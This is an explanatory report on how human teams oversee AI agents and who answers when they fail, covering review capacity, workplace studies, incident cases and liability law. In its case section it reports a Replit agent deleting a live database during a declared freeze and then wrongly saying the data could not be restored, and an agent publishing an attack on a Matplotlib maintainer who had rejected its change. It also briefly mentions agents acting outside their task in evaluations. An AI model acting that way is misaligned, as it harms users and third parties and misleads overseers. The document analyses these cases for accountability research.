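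False alarms matter less if a person makes the final decision, but they take up that person's time. When Anthropic introduced the reviewer to customers, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. It also called approval "still a human call", which remains truer of the Claude Code team's core files than of its outer layers.

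### Sixty items an hour

Suppose that agents produce 60 items an hour and one person can check 20. Two thirds of the items then go out unchecked. If the company requires every item to be checked, the queue grows by 40 an hour and reaches 320 items, or 16 hours of checking, after an eight-hour day. The company could hire two more people or slow the agents down, but it would lose much of what it hoped to save. If it does neither, it has to choose which items the person checks.

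Suppose also that 3 of the 60 items are wrong and that the person recognises every error they look at. The second assumption is optimistic, since the managers Wiles and colleagues tested found only 41% of the errors in documents from an "AI tool".

The person could check 20 items at random and catch one of the three errors on average. Random checks give the company an unbiased estimate of how often its agents are wrong, but they are a poor defence against rare and expensive errors. If only one item in a thousand is wrong, the person finds an error about every six working days and misses two for each one found.

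Alternatively, the company could rank the items by risk and have the person check the top 20. If those 20 contain two of the three errors, the person catches twice as many as with a random sample. Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes such a ranking at a software firm. Changes to the data model or to the interfaces with other programs always get human review, because they are the hardest to reverse. For changes to the application's logic, the author decides whether to wait for a reviewer.

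A ranking misses errors in items that look ordinary, and because nobody reads those items, the company may never learn that the ranking is wrong. The company could use five of the 20 checks on items picked at random from the 45 lowest-ranked. Each of the 45 would then have a one-in-nine chance of being checked, so a fault that occurs once an hour would take about nine hours to find.

The third choice is an automated checker that reads all 60 items. If it finds a third of the errors, as the best reviewer in *CR-Bench-v2* did, it catches one, the same as the random sample. If agents repair whatever the checker flags and the person still samples 20 items, the checker and the person together catch about 1.7 errors, more than either would alone.

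False alarms can remove most of this gain. Suppose the checker also flags 14 of the 57 correct items and the person has to look at every flag. The 15 flagged items take 45 minutes, which leaves time for five random checks among the other 45 items. The total caught falls to about 1.2 errors. The result may be worse if the checker is a copy of the agent that did the work and misses the same kinds of error. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote.

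None of the three methods would reliably have stopped the double payment, because each draft looked correct by itself.

### Twelve researchers, 100 minutes

A team can fall behind its agents even when everyone is in the same session. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave twelve AI researchers 100 minutes to produce empirical papers on how research ideas develop. The researchers worked in three teams of four and could freely use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot. A silent observer sat with each team and recorded what the team did with the AI's output. The participants also answered short surveys between stages and discussed the session at the end.

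All three teams complained that AI output arrived faster than they could judge it. Sankaran and Banerjee call this a consumption bottleneck, meaning too little time to read closely enough to catch false claims. Two teams admitted, in the same words, that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". About half an hour in, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment.

The other problem was that people worked in private sessions with their own AI tools. One team received a summary of its hypotheses that Claude had drafted for one member, and the others did not understand its many acronyms. In another team, people sat idle waiting for colleagues to choose a dataset. A participant wrote that AI multiplies personal work but not teamwork. When asked what they would change, the teams said they wanted to work through the stages together instead of in parallel; they did not ask for better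 models.

The observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. The teams may still have checked those 27 results, since a member could have judged a result privately or the observer could have been too busy to note the decision. The observers also logged fewer than three uses per researcher, which is very few for 100 minutes, so they probably missed much of what the researchers did.

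A pilot this small can prove very little. If a problem affected only 37% of teams, all three teams in a random sample would still show it about 5% of the time. These three were not a random sample, since they came from one organisation and worked under the same deadline. There was no comparison team without AI, and people who have to write a paper in 100 minutes would probably cut corners anyway. According to the paper's full title, "the research didn't" work, but nobody graded the teams' papers or the complete draft that an autonomous system produced from the same problem statement.

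The pilot is more useful for the experiment it suggests. Sankaran and Banerjee propose connecting the members' AI sessions and adding points where the team must evaluate results together, then comparing this setup with existing tools under the same conditions. The combination resembles the shared memory and approval gates that helped Kotalwar and colleagues' simulated teams. Claude Tag's group conversations would be one way to connect the sessions.

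### The next person's problem

Before coding agents were common, Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who built AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that such systems could do harm, but they usually thought that preventing it was the job of someone elsewhere in the supply chain.

A developer of general-purpose tools compared the work to building a machine that makes pipes that a customer then uses as gun barrels. An engineer who assembled translation software from existing components expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who deployed the software was ultimately responsible. Further down the supply chain, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users.

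Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity itself. Developers who are meant to ignore how the other parts work can also come to think it proper to ignore what the whole system is for. Work on possible harms then becomes another task to assign. One participant did not think about harms because nobody had allotted time for it. Problems that fitted into a module, such as measurable bias or privacy, got some attention. Other problems often went to contractors or junior staff, or nobody addressed them.

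People behaved differently when they could see beyond their own module. Members of a team building a body scanner tried it on one another, which led them to discuss how it might upset users. In another case, a developer received a project that the client called "object tracking". The training videos showed garment workers on shifts from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and the system would have recorded when they took breaks. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client withdrew. If an agent had prepared the videos, perhaps nobody on the team would have watched them.

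Widder and Nafus recruited some participants through their own contacts, and interviews cannot show how often this attitude leads to harm. But the interviews do suggest why the engineer and the manager in the payments unit might each assume the other is looking for duplicates, even if neither is careless.

### Defending the machine's decision

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) visited 16 workers at their workplaces, interviewed each for about an hour and a half, and had them demonstrate the systems they used. They distinguish three roles for AI: an assistant, whose advice the worker may reject; an arbiter, which makes the decision; and a manager, whose output the worker is expected to follow.

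The arbiters were systems that approved or refused loans. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances. One got a loan and the other did not, and the officer could only apologize to the friend who was refused. Branch managers had seen customers refused after medical bills or natural disasters had bankrupted them, but could do little to add this context or change the result. The bankers mainly wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different answer, which an explanation of how the model works would not necessarily tell them.

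Where AI acted as a manager, workers had to justify only their departures from its instructions. At a restaurant chain, somebody visited every week to check that the crew was following the scheduling system. One crew member wondered why the same colleague always got the same station, which an explanation of a single shift could not answer. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work. Unlike most workers, who saw only their own assignments, the analyst could see how the assignments depended on one another.

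The crew member also missed talking to managers and colleagues. An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made a similar point about small favours, such as helping someone run a script. The employee said that Claude is faster, but that each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". People learn who knows what partly through such favours, so a company may save time on each task while its staff become worse at knowing whom to ask.

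Each role came from a different kind of workplace, so the effect of the role is hard to separate from the effect of the job. SmarterArticles describes a longer study with similar findings, based on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić. When employees could not keep learning from the people to whom they explained the AI's decisions, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept whatever the AI had decided.

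### Hospitals, factories and the military

The six doctors in the study by Lee and colleagues were in a better position than the bankers because they both made the final decision and answered for it. They used systems that suggested diagnoses or marked suspicious areas on a scan. One radiologist needed more than a confidence score and wanted the software to warn that its search for a bleed might be unreliable, for instance because the slices of the scan were too thick. Experienced doctors wanted a brief signal to compare with their own judgement and trainees needed the reasoning, but the software gave both groups the same output.

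A doctor who has the right to decide may still not use an AI's advice. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists in three departments of an American hospital, where the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' judgments and came without reasons. The radiologists in only one department regularly took the results into account, having developed ways of questioning them and comparing them with what they knew. In the other two departments, a person was in charge but the AI contributed almost nothing.

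A radiologist can look at the same scan as the software, while the payments manager sees only a finished draft. The hospital findings therefore apply best to gates where the person has the original evidence and the skill to interpret it. They also cover only one expert working with one system, not a chain of agents.

Herrmann derives ten patterns from cases of predictive maintenance in factories, where AI forecasts which machines will need repair. In some of these patterns, specialists interpret the forecasts together and use what they learn to change both the system and their own procedures. This takes more effort than having one technician accept or reject each warning, but it gives the organisation a way to notice when the warnings are wrong.

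Military planners need larger teams, but in the research institute SRI's *Designing better human-machine teams*, SRI scientist Aswin Raghavan says there is "very little work on multiple humans controlling multiple agents". SRI uses language models and simulations to design such teams automatically, which could make the laborious method of Johnson and colleagues practical for larger teams. It has tested the approach on its own staff, which is not the same as observing a unit in the field.

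### Guidelines beside practice

In May 2026, a leading conference on agents published *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026), which gives 24 guidelines for teams of people and language-model agents. The researchers held a workshop with 15 experts, then took 481 recommendations from 93 papers. They condensed the material into 27 guidelines, which they reduced to 24 after trying them out with ten more experts. Each guideline is for the agent, the person working with it, the designer of the team or the organisation around it.

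Some of the guidelines match what the software companies do. One is that organisations should document what they learn from finished work. An expert objected that people "tend to write really bad documentation", and OpenAI's team tries to solve this problem by having an agent look for outdated files. Another guideline is to carry out periodic audits, and the Claude Code team's review of incidents is a narrow version of this.

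Experts at the workshop thought that agents should not be allowed to make payments or modify files. Coding agents now routinely modify files, and OpenAI's agents often merge the changes. The risk is limited because a code repository keeps earlier versions, which a team can usually restore. Payments have no such protection, so the experts' caution still makes sense for the drafting agent.

The guidelines are weaker on checking and approval. Under them, designers should have agents supply sources and signs of uncertainty, and people should use prompts that help them verify the output. But none of the 24 headline rules covers how much of the output a person has to check, who may approve it or who answers for it afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic differ most on these matters, and few organisations in the LeadDev survey had consistent standards for them.

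The evaluation also tested the guidelines only on stories, not with real teams. Yurrita and colleagues gave each of the ten experts a story in which a person's work with an agent went wrong, and asked what might have prevented it. They discarded one expert's answers because the quality dropped partway through. The other nine mostly found the guidelines clear and, for coding and legal work, relevant, but one expert asked of a travel assistant, "Who is the team here?" Every story involved a single agent, so the experts never had to consider a failure between two agents that had each done what they were told.

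## Failures, disputes and the rules that decide who answers

When a real team fails, someone has to bear the loss. Investigators, courts and companies have decided who bears it in a few well-known cases.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

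The handoff from the system to the operator failed. According to the NTSB's official investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 45 miles an hour and was still more than 100 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By design, it did not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, because Uber relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The operator was looking at a phone until about one second before the impact.

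The NTSB, a US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal fault, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, as contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut back to one operator per car less than five months before the crash.

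Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family eleven days after the crash, for a sum that Vanian could not establish (*Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, 2018). Only the operator got a criminal record. This resembles a moral crumple zone, though not a pure one, because the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

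### A refund promised by a chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. But it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied, but the airline refused.

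Air Canada failed to make sure that its chatbot's description of the rule agreed with the policy elsewhere on the same website. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also supplied the link.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The member held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, with the rest covering interest and fees.

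Records helped decide Moffatt v. Air Canada. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Air Canada did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only returned text. But the reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot worked, so it could plausibly extend to agents that act for a company.

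### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. According to his posts at the time, the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

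The freeze existed only as Lemkin's instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. An instruction works only if the agent follows it, whereas removing the agent's access to the live database would have prevented even an accidental deletion.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated an explanation that described its action as a catastrophic failure, but it had nothing to lose by doing so. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, said that the deletion should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. Replit also offered Lemkin a refund, which did not make up for his lost time.

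### A rejected change and a retracted article

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a volunteer-maintained software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected it because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh's character and motives, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

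The project's approval gate kept the change out of the library. The failure was between the agent and its operator, who had given it the means to publish and then left it largely unsupervised. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) uses the incident as an example of an agent without an owner. But according to Shambaugh, somebody later came forward anonymously as the operator, so the agent did have an owner, though Shambaugh could not find out who it was when it mattered. The incident took up Shambaugh's time and hurt his reputation, and no one has reported any consequences for the operator.

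The affair caused a second failure, in a newsroom. A reporter at Ars Technica, a technology news site, used AI tools while preparing an article about it, and the published version falsely attributed quotations to Shambaugh. The quotations had passed from the tool to the reporter and then to the site without anyone comparing them with the original blog. The reporter accepted the blame, and the site retracted the article and apologised.

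### Who found the enzyme?

People can also disagree about who deserves the credit for a team's success. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents based on its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN, October 2026).

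The Copenhagen team's work could in theory have reached the agents through Claude's training or through Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had ruled out both routes in September, saying that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

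The dispute is therefore largely about the handoff from the people who set up the search to the agents that carried it out. If a biologist told the agents which genes to examine, much of the credit belongs to the biologist. A dated record of every instruction would help settle this, but not how to share credit between two groups that reached the same result separately. The Copenhagen researchers' work may seem less new when they publish it. It is hard to say how much they could lose, because the enzyme system's function was still unknown in early October.

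### How often such failures happen

Case reports cannot show how common these failures are. The public usually learns of a failure because somebody died, sued or wrote about it, so it rarely hears about a company that pays an invoice twice and quietly gets its money back. Suppose ten companies report in one year that an agent deleted their data. The true number of deletions would be 100 if one victim in ten speaks out, or 10,000 if one in a thousand does. Even the true number would not give a failure rate, because nobody counts how often agents had the same access and did no harm.

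The cases are also skewed towards simple teams. Each failure arose between people and a single machine, so the cases provide little evidence about chains of agents. However, Imas and colleagues mention that agents in cybersecurity evaluations acted together outside their task in July 2026.

### Oversight and product liability in Europe

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These are mostly systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or parts of products that already need safety approval. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against over-relying on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

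Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Requiring authority excludes an overseer who can only watch. But the Act does not limit how many systems one person may oversee or specify how much of the output that person must check.

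These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) describes the change.

The AI Act also does little for someone who wants compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but Medsker and Virmani point out that it has withdrawn the proposal. Most of the new European law on compensation is therefore in the revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

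Several of its provisions suit systems made of modules. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the whole product. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves. This solves the problem of many hands for the victim, though not for the companies. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer therefore could not escape liability just because its product had changed its own settings, as the lift system that Matthias imagined did.

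The directive also gives makers a reason to keep good records. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not, the court presumes the product was defective. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work at all. A company that loses money because of faulty software must rely on other laws.

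### California and Singapore

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. The law would make an argument like Air Canada's much harder to use, but a court must still decide who is liable among the developer, the company that modified the system and the one that used it.

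Many specialists share the law's premise. According to SmarterArticles, 72% of 29 experts in the MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG panel agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. In practice, this means restricting which tools and data an agent can reach, and having a person approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments. The framework also recommends checking over time whether human oversight still works, because people come to trust a system that has been reliable.

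Singapore's framework fits the payments unit better than the other three texts do because it was written with agents in mind. But a company can ignore it without breaking the law. At most, a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Who answers for the second payment

If the supplier is bankrupt and cannot return the money, the company might turn to the vendor of the matching agent. The Product Liability Directive would not help, because the company is not a natural person and has lost only money. In California, the vendor could not argue that the agent had acted autonomously, but it could point out that the agent's instructions did not include a check for duplicates. If the company's engineer wrote those instructions, the company would probably bear the loss, unless its contract with the vendor provides otherwise.

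The developer of the underlying language model is even further removed from the payment. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) considers liability gaps especially serious for such developers. In this case the gap may be fair, since nothing suggests the model was at fault.

Responsibility towards outsiders is clearer. Suppose the company adds a check for duplicates, and the matching agent then rejects a genuine invoice from a supplier that sends many similar ones. The company still owes the supplier the money. It can argue with its engineer or vendor about the cause, but by the reasoning in *Moffatt*, it could not avoid the debt by blaming the agent.

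Tax and accounting laws generally require the company to keep invoices and payment records for years. The AI Act will not require it to keep the agents' logs, even after December 2027, because matching invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk purposes. The company would therefore have proof that it paid twice, but it might have deleted the matching agent's instructions, which would explain why it paid the second time.

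This could change if the company added an orchestrator that assigned work to clerks according to their behaviour, or that evaluated their performance. Both uses are on the high-risk list, so the company would have to keep the orchestrator's logs for at least six months. That may still be too short, because if an auditor discovers the second payment after nine months, a company that kept only the minimum will have deleted the logs.

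### Named owners and permission limits

Kolt (2026) compares AI agents with people who act on someone else's behalf, such as brokers or company directors. The law usually controls them through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these methods might not work for AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at great speed and scale, and that governing such agents requires new technical and legal infrastructure. Companies can already build some of it.

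An essay in Undark (2026) proposes two of the basic parts. The first is a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises an agent and remains answerable for what it does, even if it exceeds its limits. The second is an "authority envelope", which defines what the agent may do, to whom, with which data and under what conditions. Permission to "use email" would be too vague. The matching agent might instead be allowed to ask existing suppliers for missing order numbers, but required to stop and consult its owner if a supplier's bank details have changed.

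A useful record of ownership would state the owner's name and powers, and who takes over when the owner is away or leaves. Without a named successor, an agent can keep running after its owner has left. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that "set it and forget it" agents, which keep running after their task has ended, are like stray dogs. With a public human-of-record, Shambaugh would have known whom to contact.

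Naming someone as responsible for an agent does not show that they deserve the blame when it fails, nor does it guarantee careful checking. Undark's rule that owners answer even for what an agent does outside its limits helps victims by giving them someone to approach. However, it could be unfair to an employee who was given no means of enforcing those limits, so the company should bear the cost in such cases.

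Permission limits work before harm occurs and do not depend on anyone's attention. Examples include Replit's separation of databases and the payments unit's rule that agents can draft payments but not send them. However, limits only stop actions that somebody thought to forbid, and the second payment was within everyone's permissions. Narrow permissions can even make such errors harder to see, for instance if the matching agent is not allowed to read the list of past payments.

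### Agent identities and logs of delegation

Looking up an agent's owner requires knowing which agent acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain that this is harder than identifying an employee because agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. Even today, what looks like one agent is often several instances of different models. Arbel and colleagues distinguish a "thin" identity, which links an action to a person or company behind it, from a "thick" one, which identifies the agent itself as something that persists over time.

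A thin identity is enough for most questions about the payments unit. If a supplier's billing agent sends an invoice, the company needs to know that the agent really acts for the supplier. Thick identity matters more when somebody wants to correct an agent. Suppose the company runs five copies of the matching agent, each with its own notes, and one has stopped warning about duplicates. An investigator has to find that copy and any copies made from it since. Neither kind of identity can show whether an agent was doing what its owner wanted.

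A delegation log records who gave which task to whom, under what limits, and with what result. For the double payment, it might contain these entries.

| | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the record | Reading agent, from an e-mail | Clerk, from a paper invoice |
| Check by the matching agent | Order 4471 exists | Order 4471 exists |
| Instructions in use | Third version, by the engineer | Third version, by the engineer |
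| Draft | Drafting agent | Drafting agent |
| Approval | Manager, after 20 seconds | Manager, after 15 seconds |

Neither entry looks wrong by itself, but together they show that the unit used one order twice, and they identify the instructions and their author. They don't show whether the engineer left out the check or the company never asked for it, unless the original request was also saved. They also don't show whether 15 seconds was careless or all the time the manager had.

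The longer a chain of handoffs, the less likely its log is to be complete. If the software has a 98% chance of recording each handoff, it will record all of them about 90% of the time in a chain of five, but only 36% of the time in a chain of fifty. Weinstock expects much longer chains. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Weinstock describes a person who gives a task to an agent, which distributes it among thousands of other agents, so that nobody can easily reconstruct what happened.

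The statistician Kaiser Fung doubts that this is a technical problem. In *AI dog collars* (2026), Fung writes that outsiders may be unable to work out what a group of agents did, but that vendors have extensive logs and certainly can. Fung asks what incentive vendors have to do so. The Product Liability Directive provides one when a person is injured. A business customer may need a contract that gives it access to the logs.

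### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Owners, identities and logs are of little use if an agent has no owner who can be found. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, propose sorting agents by how dangerous they are and how firmly they are tied to someone responsible. They take the idea from medieval English law, which had different rules for dogs, foxes and wolves. Weinstock gave the examples in the table to the Harvard Gazette.

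| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: the agent that attacked the volunteer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Someone hurt by a dog can sue its owner, whether the dog is a Pomeranian or a pit bull. To identify who is responsible for an owned AI agent, researchers propose a "digital collar" that also lists the agent's capabilities. A bank's website could then turn away any agent without a collar. Dangerous agents with owners also need closer regulation.

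In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), Seán Boddy and colleagues propose that agents without an owner could be incorporated, much like companies. An incorporated agent would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network, so that victims would have something to claim against. Boddy and colleagues think ownerless agents might choose to incorporate to gain access.

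Fung rejects the idea that some agents are beyond control, because developers wrote them and could restrain them if they chose to. Fung also sees little point in a collar that is read only after devastating damage has been done. This second objection overlooks that a bank could check an agent's collar before letting it in, though that would work only if most websites did the same and collars were hard to forge.

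Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reject the idea of agents as legal subjects and argue that courts can attribute an agent's conduct to identifiable people, since the law has always inferred or assigned intent without looking into anyone's mind. The Harvard researchers would reply that wolves are the agents for which no such person can be identified. How serious the disagreement is depends on how many wolves there will be. The agent in the Matplotlib affair seemed to have no owner until one came forward, which suggests that some apparent wolves and foxes are dogs whose owners have not yet been identified.

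Another objection is to incorporation itself. Non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders, according to the abstract of a legal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law can question, prosecute and replace these people. An incorporated agent might have money but no officeholder. A victim could then receive compensation without anyone having to explain what had happened, which would be liability without accountability in the terms used for the payments unit.

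An earlier essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticized a similar comparison with dogs, made by the philosopher John Sullins, because machines, unlike dogs, are engineered by humans. The same objection applies to the Harvard proposal. A dog has an owner but no manufacturer, so rules modelled on dogs could focus too much on the company that uses an agent and too little on the one that built it.

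Other ways of sorting agents avoid this. The article that Marginal Revolution quotes sorts them by whether one firm both built and deployed the agent, one known firm built it and another deployed it, or neither firm can be identified. A policy brief from the European think tank interface sorts agents by their degree of autonomy, following laws on self-driving cars that shift liability from the driver to the manufacturer as the driver loses control. *Acting with AI* (2026) sorts them by how they interact with people, distinguishing an agent that a person uses as a tool from one that plans with the person or drifts from its assignment.

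Under the Harvard scheme, the payments unit's drafting agent is close to a Pomeranian while it can only prepare payments. It would move towards a pit bull if the company let it send them, because Weinstock regards access to money as a major source of danger. Sorting by firm would draw attention to how the vendor and the company divided the work. Sorting by autonomy or interaction would help decide how much the manager could really control. But all these schemes classify one agent or one relationship at a time, whereas the second payment came from a combination of parts that were harmless on their own.
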